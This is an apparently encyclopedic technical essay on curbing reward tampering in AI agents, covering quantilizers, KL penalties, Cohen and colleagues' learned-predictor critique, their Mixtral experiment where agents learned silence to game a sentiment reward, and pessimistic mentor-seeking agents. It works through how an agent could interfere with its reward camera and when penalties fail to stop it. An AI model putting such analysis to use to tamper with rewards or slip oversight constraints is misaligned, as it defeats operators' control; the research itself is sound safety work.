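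If the sceptics are right, developers who want a system that discovers new things will have to add another kind of training, and the simple argument no longer covers the result. For example, a program that copies Pac-Man players who are always kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if it then continues to learn by maximising its score. Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to treat imitation learners more leniently than long-term planning agents, but such a rule would have to account for everything developers do to a system after the imitation stage. That stage is seldom the last. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes the leading language models of 2024 as reinforcement learners with a penalty that kept them close to an imitator.

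## Quantilizers and penalties for departing from human behaviour

An imitation learner does no better work than the person it copies. Designers who want better work have to bring back some search for high reward, which also brings back some of the incentive to interfere with the camera. They can limit that incentive by starting from a base policy, a trusted and usually human-like way of behaving, and restricting how far the search may depart from it.

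### Drawing from the best plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for this purpose while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It needs a base policy B that gives every plan a probability, a utility function that scores plans, and a number q between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps the top plans whose combined probability under B is q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under B. With q = 1, the agent follows the base policy. As q shrinks towards 0, it behaves more like an ordinary maximiser limited to plans B might produce.

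MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not that causes a crash. Human traders rarely come up with plans that would crash the market, so a quantilizer that samples from human traders' plans rarely picks one either.

The guarantee takes a few lines to prove. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a. If a is among the best plans, Q(a) is B(a)/q, because the agent has spread the base policy's probability over a fraction q of it. If a is not among them, Q(a) is 0. A plan on the boundary gets something in between. So Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every plan. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

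E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_B[c].

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. Designers do not have to know what the cost is, or even that it exists, as long as the base policy seldom incurs it.

No other rule with this guarantee scores higher. Suppose a rule gave some plan a probability above B(a)/q. If the whole cost fell on that plan, the rule's expected cost would be more than 1/q times the base policy's. A rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible cost therefore has to keep each plan's probability at or below B(a)/q. It scores highest by giving the highest-scoring plans as much probability as this limit allows, as the quantilizer does. According to the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers*, the important part of Taylor's work is that designers who know only that the base policy's expected loss is bounded can't do better than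 a quantilizer.

### One plan in a million

Suppose a worker's plans for the year interfere with the camera one time in 1,000,000, and interference takes ten days to prepare and always succeeds. It then yields 355, more than any honest plan. A maximiser that can find the plan chooses it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws it with probability 100 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000.

This figure does not depend on the chance of success p or the preparation time s from the first section. Once the plan is among the best 1%, making it more attractive cannot raise its probability. The agent may still expect the most reward from interfering, but it can't simply choose to interfere.

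The protection weakens with repetition. If the agent makes 10,000 independent draws, the probability that at least one of them interferes is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The worker's total over the same number of plans would be only about 1%. To keep the quantilizer's total below 5%, the designers would have to raise q to about 0.2, and the quantilizer would then be little better than the worker.

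### Choosing q

A smaller q leads to better honest work but more risk. Suppose the worker's honest plans average between 0.5 and 0.9 a day, with every value equally likely, and that the operators consider interference as bad as losing 1,000,000 units of reward. The worker's expected hidden cost is then 1 unit a year. The last column subtracts the worst-case hidden cost, 1/q, from the expected reward.

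| q | Expected reward from honest plans | Chance of interfering | Worst-case hidden cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the worker) | 255.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 254.5 |
| 0.5 | 292.0 | 1 in 500,000 | 2 | 290.0 |
| 0.1 | 321.2 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 311.2 |
| 0.01 | 327.8 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 227.8 |
| 0.001 | 328.4 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | −671.6 |

The best q here is about 0.12. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds less than 7 units of reward and multiplies the risk by ten. If the worker's expected hidden cost were 73 units or more, no q below 1 would be worth using, and the designers should use imitation instead.

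*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a general form of the guarantee behind this calculation. The calculation requires two numbers that operators seldom have, the size of the harm and how often the base policy causes it. If operators inspect n independent records and find no interference, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean records.

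The guarantee also requires that a plan's true value not exceed its score by more than a known amount, though its hidden cost may be large. Suppose half of the worker's plans have hidden harms of 1,000 and the other half have hidden benefits of 1,000. The worker breaks even on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could draw only from the harmful half. Taylor had noticed this difficulty with base policies whose ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Carey proved that if hidden benefits are unlimited and hidden harms are limited, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. That last case seems the natural one for an agent with wide influence, since the remote effects of ordinary decisions can be enormously good or bad.

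### When harm takes several steps

The 63% in the example comes from adding up many small, separate risks. The risks multiply if a harmful plan consists of steps that the agent chooses separately.

Suppose that interfering takes six steps on six different days, and that the worker has a one-in-ten chance of taking each step for innocent reasons. The worker would complete all six with probability 1 in 1,000,000. The agent chooses afresh each day from the best 10% of the worker's actions, scoring each action by the reward it will lead to over the year. If the next step towards the camera always scores highest, the agent takes it every day and is certain to interfere. Each choice stays within its cap of 1/q, but the cap on a sequence of n choices is (1/q)^n.

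The agent could instead apply q = 0.1 once, to the whole year. The six-step plan would then have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, but most of the benefit of selection would be lost. If the worker's results vary independently from day to day over the same range of 0.5 to 0.9, good and bad days largely cancel out over a year. Choosing among the best 10% of whole years therefore brings only about 259, barely above the worker's 255.5, while choosing among the best 10% of actions every day brings 321.2.

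*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* looks for a way between these by extending the quantilizer to Markov decision processes, the standard model of a series of decisions in which each action affects what the agent faces next. It shows that a computer can find the best such policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not qualitatively harder than ordinary planning. However, the result assumes that costs are independent across decisions, which does not hold for the six-step plan because its steps are harmful only in combination.

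### Harm already in the base policy

The quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the base policy. If one in 100 plans drawn from that policy interferes with reward provision, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose only plans that interfere.

Nobody can write down the full distribution of what a sensible person would do, so the practical choice is a generative model, such as a language model trained on human text. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the simplest construction. The operators ask the model how a good person would carry out the task, draw N answers, and keep the one with the highest score. Any given answer is at most N times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw, so N corresponds to 1/q.

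The post questions how much this achieves. Drawing 100 answers and keeping the best gives about 6.6 bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the computation, so developers would usually gain more from a larger model. Asking for a good person may produce someone who only believes they are good. As the number of answers grows, the best one comes from further out in the model's distribution, where the model may be imitating a brilliant scientist with a dangerous invention, or a deceptive AI posing as one. A commenter replied that quantilizers were never meant to be safer than the models they sample from, only safer than agents that optimise without a limit. The commenter also thought that gaps in the base model's safety mattered more than the statistical trade-off, and suggested training a second model on the selected answers to save computation.

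Best-of-N sampling also works only when a good answer turns up in a feasible number of draws. An agent that had to search for its plans would need another method. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a participant called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Early results on corrupted rewards

Some of the first analysis and experiments came from work on rewards that are wrong in some situations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state of the world a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. In its example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it full reward. They proved that without some assumption about where the errors lie, every agent is close to helpless. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the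 one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

They then assumed that at most k of n states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and remain there, and that high rewards are common. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays in it. At least (1 − δ)n states qualify and at most k of them are corrupt, so its average true reward is at least

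δ·(1 − k/((1 − δ)n)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/n), which guarantees an average of (1 − √(k/n))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 compared with an agent that knows the truth. An ordinary reward-maximiser can lose almost everything under the same conditions, because it goes to the corrupt state.

The base policy chooses uniformly among states and uses no human model, so the guarantee depends on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues thought this plausible for wireheading, since overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate series of actions. Their proof also assumes that the agent's actions cannot change which states are corrupt. They left open the case where they can, as when an agent tapes a 1 over the lens and so corrupts every state it visits afterwards.

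They tested the idea on a grid with one corrupt tile, which shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9. The figures below are average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | One goal tile | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning (random, but favours high values) | 0.035 | 0.111 |
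| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.765 |

Ordinary randomness did not help much, because the agent still favoured the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent's results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.35 in the four-goal case, because it picked one tile permanently and its performance depended on which tile it picked.

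Carey then used human demonstrations and gave his agents misleading scores in three simulated tasks. A car had to reach a finishing line but earned its score for moving right. A one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned its score for leaning forwards. In a pinball game, the player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers did not want. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate only the best-scoring demonstrations.

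The reinforcement learners exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true results. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat the plain imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator at the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, where trapping the ball could only lower the true score. The experiments were small and the trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, so the results show that departing from the demonstrations can be less harmful than full optimisation, but not that it reliably beats copying.

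### The price of a rare plan

Developers of language models have mostly used a different restriction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for departing from the base model. If π is the trained policy, B the base model, U the reward and β the strength of the penalty, training maximises

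E[U] − β·KL(π‖B), where KL(π‖B) = Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/B(a)).

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If the agent makes the one-in-a-million plan certain, the sum has a single term, ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. Making the plan only probable gives a much smaller divergence.

| Chance of interfering | KL divergence from the worker |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 nats |
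| 1% | 0.08 nats |
| 10% | 1.1 nats |
| 50% | 6.2 nats |
| Certain | 13.8 nats |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from the base policy of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and interferes at most once in 10,000 draws. An agent limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could interfere 38% of the time. KL divergence is an average over plans, so this agent can use all 4.6 nats to make one plan much more likely, whereas the quantilizer limits how much more likely any plan can become.

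The protection a penalty gives also depends on how much reward is at stake. The best penalised policy multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose all honest plans are worth 255.5, so interference that is certain to succeed gains 99.5. The agent then interferes about 2% of the time with β = 10 and 99.8% of the time with β = 5. If interference succeeds only nine times in ten, the gain is 64, and the agent with β = 5 interferes 27% of the time. Unlike the quantilizer's bound, this protection weakens as p rises and s falls. Designers would have to set β for the most tempting plan the agent might discover.

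The penalty is still useful. According to Cohen and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Leo Gao and others found that as a policy moved away from its base model, its true performance rose and then fell along a roughly quadratic curve, so stopping early helps. But that experiment involved ordinary errors in a reward model, which are less attractive to an agent than full control of its reward.

### A learned predictor as the base policy

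The discussion so far has treated the base policy as the worker's own behaviour. In practice, it is a model that predicts the worker, and Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this undermines the penalty.

Training a predictor on a person's behaviour makes KL(person‖predictor) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent‖predictor) small, but neither limits KL(agent‖person), the quantity the designers care about. Suppose the worker would never cover the camera, but the predictor assigns this a probability of one in a thousand because it was trained on too little data to rule it out. The predictor is still an excellent model of the worker. An agent that matches the predictor exactly, and so covers the camera one time in a thousand, has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the worker.

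The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable model of the person and gives a model with a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^−L. Let E be an event that has never happened. For each model of the person, there is also a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then seeks the agent's reward. The twin's program is Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. When E happens, the predictor therefore gives a fixed share of its probability to reward-seeking, whatever the person would have done.

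The agent has only to take up this possibility. The theorem states that once E occurs, some policy comes as close as one likes to the highest achievable utility, and its KL divergence from the predictor stays below a bound proportional to the combined length of four programs:

- a search for good plans, with a few lines of logic to go with it
- the utility function, which is short if it just adds up rewards
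- a description of E
- a number built from the target utility and the predictor's own record, which may be simple if designers are unlucky

If Δ were 20 bits, the share would be about one in a million and the divergence from human behaviour about 13.9 nats, almost the same as in the camera problem. Realistic programs would be longer. At 1,000 bits, the divergence would be about 693 nats, which a penalty that allows only 10 or 20 nats over the agent's whole life would prevent. But if the agent produces a million words or word-pieces in its life, 693 nats averages less than 0.001 nats each, which a designer would hardly notice, so the designer needs to watch the lifetime total instead.

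More data from the person does not solve this problem. The amount of training data affects the bound only because, as more things happen, the simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event of a person's last month with the simplest new event of their second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe limit on KL divergence can hardly rise with experience. They add that developers of self-driving cars have met a practical version of this problem, since unprecedented road conditions keep turning up in enormous datasets.

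An imitation learner that samples from the same predictor would act on the twin only about as often as the twin's tiny weight implies. The danger comes from combining a predictor that leaves many possibilities open with an optimiser that searches for whatever the predictor has not ruled out.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model, Mixtral, which supplied both the base policy and the environment. The agent played a teacher talking with a student, and the unmodified model wrote the student's lines. Another program scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

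They found the usual constant penalty hard to tune. Once the agent discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to restrain it stopped it from learning anything. So they built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had learnt too little.

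The agents learnt to say nothing. When the teacher gave an empty answer, the student tended to do the same, which the judging program scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty answers also left room for many more exchanges, and agents with a budget of 20 nats switched from double to single line spacing to fit in even more. Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few replies. Once the conversation had become silent, the base model also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence.

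With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations (e^10 ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." The agent had stayed close to the base model but had probably moved much further from the people that model was trained to imitate. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teacher above the 10-nat teacher in about 85% of paired comparisons, and above the 20-nat teacher in about 89%.

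Giving the agent a longer conversation with the same total budget lowered the average divergence per token, but did not make empty replies less frequent. They were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20.

The experiment supports part of the argument, namely that a predictor allows simple behaviour that its human sources would not show, and that an optimiser finds it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm their claim that nearly optimal plans tend to be simple because they are optimal, since silence was simple for other reasons. The models were also not capable enough to show the predicted takeover, and the theorem concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can run.

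### Penalising what the person might not do

Their remedy keeps the penalty but uses the cautious imitator from the previous section as the base policy. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator acts only as far as its plausible models agree, so with high probability it is never more likely than the person to take any given action. The agent's KL divergence from the person is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so keeping the agent within b nats of the imitator also keeps it within b nats of the person. If the person would never cover the camera and the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the penalty is infinite for an agent with any chance of covering it.

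In unfamiliar situations the plausible models may not agree on any action. Every action then carries a prohibitive penalty, so the agent has to be allowed to stop and ask for help. Nobody has a practical way of computing this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible ones, but they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every serious possibility. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

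With this remedy, the penalty works only as well as one based on the person. If the worker really would interfere once in a million plans, the agent can still choose an interfering plan with certainty and incur a penalty of 13.8 nats.

### Which departures to penalise

The penalty can fail even when the base policy is exactly right, if a few outcomes have enormous rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward U as the true value V plus an error X. Its results depend on whether X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If rewards under the base policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to 0.

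For example, suppose that the base policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t². It then gets a reward above 1,000,000 once in 10^12 tries. An agent that does so once in 100,000 tries adds at least 10 to its average reward, and its divergence from the base policy is about 0.00001 × ln(10,000,000), or 0.00016 nats. The agent behaves like the base policy almost all the time, so if extreme true values are rare enough, its average true value is hardly better than the base policy's, however high its average reward.

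When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues point out that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice, and that obvious ways of relaxing it do not work.

They prove a similar pair of results for an agent that picks at random among actions whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is how a quantilizer behaves as q shrinks. If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the base policy's average. Very strict selection then picks actions whose reward is high because of error, and a moderate q does better than a tiny one.

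To see which case applies to existing systems, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models for language, and 16,000 sequences from a language model with the larger of the two. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores, and a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would add about 13.4 nats of KL divergence and gain only 0.026 in reward. The catastrophic version of the problem therefore seems not to affect those reward models, though Kwa and colleagues expect that later sources of reward might have heavier tails. They recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward, which rules the problem out.

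The camera's reward is bounded at 1 a day, so this failure cannot occur there. The remaining plan earns 355 instead of 255.5, and for it the choice of what to compare matters more. An agent could cover the lens with a single action on the first day and act normally for the rest of the year. Kwa and colleagues' definition averages the divergence between action probabilities over the states the agent visits. The one surprising action contributes 13.8 nats, so the average over 365 days is only about 0.04 nats. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and co-authors, proposes comparing state occupancy instead, meaning how much time the agent spends in each state. If the worker's camera is covered one day in a million and the agent's is covered almost every day, the divergence in occupancy is nearly 13.8 nats.

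According to Kwa and colleagues, their theorem shows that KL divergence has an inherent weakness even when it measures occupancy, because an agent can visit a few states with extremely high reward so rarely that the divergence barely changes. Total variation distance, another common measure, is worse. It adds up the differences in probability without taking logarithms. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a limit on total variation, only the reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could cover the camera 1% of the time although the worker never would, whereas any finite KL limit rules out actions that the base policy would never take.

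For a bounded reward, then, occupancy is a better quantity to penalise than averaged action probabilities, and KL divergence is a better measure than total variation. Even so, the penalty only offsets the incentive to intervene. In the camera problem, the agent would gain 99.5 by intervening, so an occupancy penalty of 13.8 nats deters it only if β is above about 7.2.

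## Pessimistic agents that ask for help

A KL penalty discourages an agent from acting unlike a person but doesn't change how it forecasts reward. A pessimistic agent forecasts differently, valuing each plan at the lowest reward it could plausibly earn. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed one in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* to deal with harms that nobody has thought to list. If designers could list every bad outcome, they could program an agent to avoid them all, but nobody can do that for a complicated world. The design violates the second of the original argument's six assumptions, that an agent will gather information when the benefit outweighs the loss from gathering it.

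### Planning for the worst plausible world

Like BoMAI, the agent keeps a weighted list of world-models, which may be infinitely long, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. These models form the plausible set. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty strength in the previous section.)
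2. It works out what each policy would earn under every model in the set and keeps the lowest figure, the policy's pessimistic value.
3. It follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

If V_ν(π) is the expected future reward of policy π when world-model ν is true, the agent picks the π that maximises

min V_ν(π), taken over every ν in the plausible set.

Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

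Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With β = 0.5, the set contains only the first model, so the agent plans for the most probable world, as BoMAI does. The set contains two models with β = 0.85, three with β = 0.95, and all four with β = 0.99.

A pessimistic agent avoids anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it what works. Cohen and Hutter prefer mentoring to having a person watch and intervene, because a person may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster even if they would never take those actions themselves.

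The agent keeps a second weighted list, of policies the mentor might be following, and updates it only from the mentor's actions. At each step it draws one mentor policy and one world-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates X, the value of following that policy in that world. Y is the pessimistic value of the agent's best plan, and Z is a random positive number. The agent asks the mentor to choose if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, which means that every plan open to the agent could plausibly earn nothing. If Z is drawn evenly between 0 and 2, for example, an agent with X = 0.9 and Y = 0.7 asks 10% of the time.

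### Matching the mentor and respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's list of world-models includes the true world and that its list of policies includes the mentor's true policy. They also assume that the agent's actual reward never falls below some small positive number. The agent may believe that it could earn 0, but it never does. If the box can show 0, designers would have to rescale the reward.

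Under these conditions, with probability 1,

lim inf (V_agent − V_mentor) ≥ 0 as time goes on,

and the probability of asking goes to 0. As with BoMAI, the models the agent relies on eventually predict correctly what follows from its behaviour. If the mentor's way of acting kept looking much better than the agent's own plan, the agent would keep asking, and so would learn what the mentor's actions lead to. The models would then agree on the mentor's results, and the agent could follow the same policy itself.

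There is no bound on how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that bounds on lost reward are impossible in fully general environments, because an agent can fall into a trap it could not foresee. Both values in the formula also start from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had already ruined its surroundings could satisfy the theorem if the mentor would do badly from there too. Proving that the agent is safe therefore requires a separate result.

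That result concerns an event E that has never happened, such as the covering of the camera. Let w be the prior weight of the true world-model. Give this model a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 for ever, and let c be the twin's prior weight divided by w. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

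1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so their weights keep the ratio c. The true model's weight may fall by chance, but the probability that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. Unless it falls too far, the twin's weight stays above 1 − β, the largest share the plausible set can leave out, so the set must include the twin. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent chooses a policy with a positive pessimistic value, or asks the mentor for help if there is none.

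Designers do not have to describe E or even recognise it when it occurs. But the list of world-models has to include the twin, and this requires that a program with limited time and memory could tell from the history whether an action causes E.

The theorem requires a great deal of pessimism. If w is 0.1 and the twin takes 20 more bits to describe than the true model, c is about one in a million. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, β must then be above 0.999999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first, as with the cautious imitator, could make w large, but it would not increase c, because the ratio stays fixed until E happens.

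Under the first corollary, the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 1 as β does, provided a program of the same limited kind can identify such actions. The second is that, with high probability, an unprecedented event is not useful to the agent for earning what it counts as reward. Such an event can be on a causal path to the reward, but no plan that includes it has a positive pessimistic value.

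The guarantee applies only to an event's first occurrence. Once the mentor has covered the camera to clean the lens, "covering the camera" has a precedent. The guarantee would still apply to a narrower event, such as covering the camera with a sheet of paper that has a 1 on it, but that event has a longer description and so a smaller c.

### Why the agent keeps working

Suppose the agent's set of plausible models contains both the distal and the proximal model. Honest work earns 0.7 a day under either. Interfering with the camera earns 1 a day under the proximal model and 0 under the distal one, because the box falls to 0 when nobody works. The worst case is 0.7 for working and 0 for interfering, so a pessimistic agent works.

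The table applies this to a whole year, assuming ten days of preparation, a 0.9 chance of success and one day's reward lost to the test.

| Plan | Proximal model | Distal model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 255.5 | 255.5 | 255.5 |
| Interfere and stop working | 319.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the test, then do what the result favours | 318.6 | 254.8 | 254.8 |

An ordinary agent runs the test if it gives the proximal model a probability above about 1.1%. The pessimistic agent declines even at 99% if β is high enough to keep the distal model in its set, because the test only wastes a day under that model.

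However good the agent becomes at interfering, the worst case of interfering cannot exceed 255.5 at any value of p or s, because under the distal model nothing done to the camera can earn more than honest work. Interfering can tie with honest work if the agent can cover the camera instantly and without risk and then keeps working, or if the test loses no reward. Cohen and Hutter's agent breaks ties arbitrarily. A β close enough to 1 would remove the tie by including the twin under which covering the camera ends all reward.

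### Losing the distal model

If the plausible set contains neither the distal model nor such a twin, interference is worth 319.5 and work is worth 255.5, so the agent interferes.

The designers might set β too low. If the agent gives the proximal model a weight of 0.97 and the distal model 0.03, a β of 0.95 leaves only the proximal model in the set.

The distal model might also start with very little weight, because designers usually care about something harder to describe than a number on a box, such as whether the operators are satisfied. If describing that takes 20 bits more than describing the camera's pixels, the distal model starts out about a million times less likely than the other model, and β would have to be above roughly 0.999999 for the agent to include it.

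An accident could also discredit the distal model. Suppose glare makes the text-recognition program misread the box, the reward follows the misreading, and the agent can tell from other evidence what the box really showed. A distal model that allows for no errors is ruled out at once. One that expects a misreading once in 1,000 readings falls from equal weight to about 0.1% after the first misreading and one in a million after the second. An agent with β = 0.9999 would keep the model after the first misreading and drop it after the second.

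Designers could do the same damage on purpose by taping a 1 over the lens. This experiment is useful for someone who has to find the right variable in an agent's world-model, but it would teach a pessimistic agent that the distal model is false.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for a system that learns from records of harm. Under one theory, a record of harm means that harm occurred, while under another it means only that the equipment recorded harm. Their relative weight stays the same while the equipment works, but the first theory loses weight, perhaps dramatically, the first time the equipment fails. Until then, a large enough plausible set will probably contain both. If the first theory also treats tampering as harmful, the system can try to avoid the first instance of tampering, but nothing comparable holds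 after that.

In their paper, Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that their pessimistic agent would not wirehead. They ask readers to take the argument for worrying more seriously than the argument for reassurance, and to demand more rigour from the latter.

### Doing better than the mentor

An imitation learner should also match its mentor and ask less and less often. The reason to build a pessimistic agent instead is that it might outperform the mentor, and Cohen and Hutter again offer an informal argument for this. An agent with almost no pessimism plans for the most probable world and should come close to the best possible performance, which people do not. Unless performance collapses at some point as β rises, a fairly pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a person. They hesitantly suggest that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be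 real on the evidence they already have. Cohen also told Hear This Idea that an agent could draw many confident conclusions just from seeing the results of human-like actions.

The formal support is a toy example in which a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, however high β is. So the agent improves on its mentor, but only by more often choosing an option the mentor had already chosen many times.

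The camera problem allows a similar gain. If the worker's methods yield between 0.5 and 0.9 a day, an agent that learned which ones work best could earn up to 328.5 a year. But the twins that deter the agent from covering the camera also deter it from harmless novelties, including methods nobody has tried, because the safety theorem applies to any unprecedented event that is simple enough to check, good or bad.

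The informal argument's 99% is also far below the β of 0.999999999 that the safety theorem needed in the example above. People surely overlook many patterns that are 99% certain, and presumably far fewer that are certain to nine decimal places. Nobody has shown that a single value of β gives both useful gains and a meaningful guarantee in a complicated world. Asymptotic optimality, a stronger formal result on performance, would require the agent to become as good as possible in every environment, and Cohen and Hutter proved elsewhere that this rules out safe behaviour. Cohen said in the interview that he would rather developers stuck with imitation learning and left his other designs alone.

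The coin example also shows a gap in the guarantee. Someone watching the choices would eventually become 99% sure that the coin was biased, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. With β close to 1, the safety theorem implies that the agent will probably not make the choice that convinces the observer, so the mentor will probably make it, with an ordinary toss. An agent can therefore create a situation in which an innocent action by the mentor completes something the mentor alone would rarely have caused.

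### Too many questions

Raising β adds less and less plausible models, some of which predict disaster for every action. The agent's best pessimistic value is then 0, and it has to ask the mentor every time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent asks only finitely many times, but they don't prove how many. If the mentor has to make a million decisions before the agent becomes useful, using the agent may be no better than having the mentor do the work.

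In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) limit how many questions the agent can ask. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs because it can't recover from a catastrophe. A 99.9% chance of getting through each day leaves only about a 69% chance of getting through a year.

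In general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in the standard setting, where mistakes do no permanent harm, then some algorithm can make both its rate of asking and its regret (its shortfall against a benchmark) go to 0 over time. Asking for help makes up for the danger of permanent harm, but it doesn't let an algorithm learn a policy that it couldn't learn in the standard setting.

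*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to Markov decision processes in which some actions have permanent effects and the number of possible states is infinite. The agent's total regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than its running time. If questions grew with the square root of time, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million. Plaut and colleagues say theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment that never resets.

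The 2025 paper's result is stronger than that of Cohen and Hutter, who prove only that the probability of asking goes to 0 in the limit, but it also requires stronger assumptions. The agent in the 2025 paper transfers what it learns between similar states, so somebody has to define similarity. In the camera's picture, a sheet of paper with a 1 on it looks very much like a box that displays 1. A similarity measure based only on that picture could lead the agent to treat the situation it most needs to ask about as familiar.

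### Missing models and impossible searches

The safety theorem does not apply if the true world-model is missing from the agent's list. Its twin would then be missing as well, and the remaining models could all be wrong about the same plan. It is easy to accept that the true model is on the list if the list contains every computable world-model, but no machine can use such a list. A list short enough to use will almost certainly omit the true model of a world that contains people.

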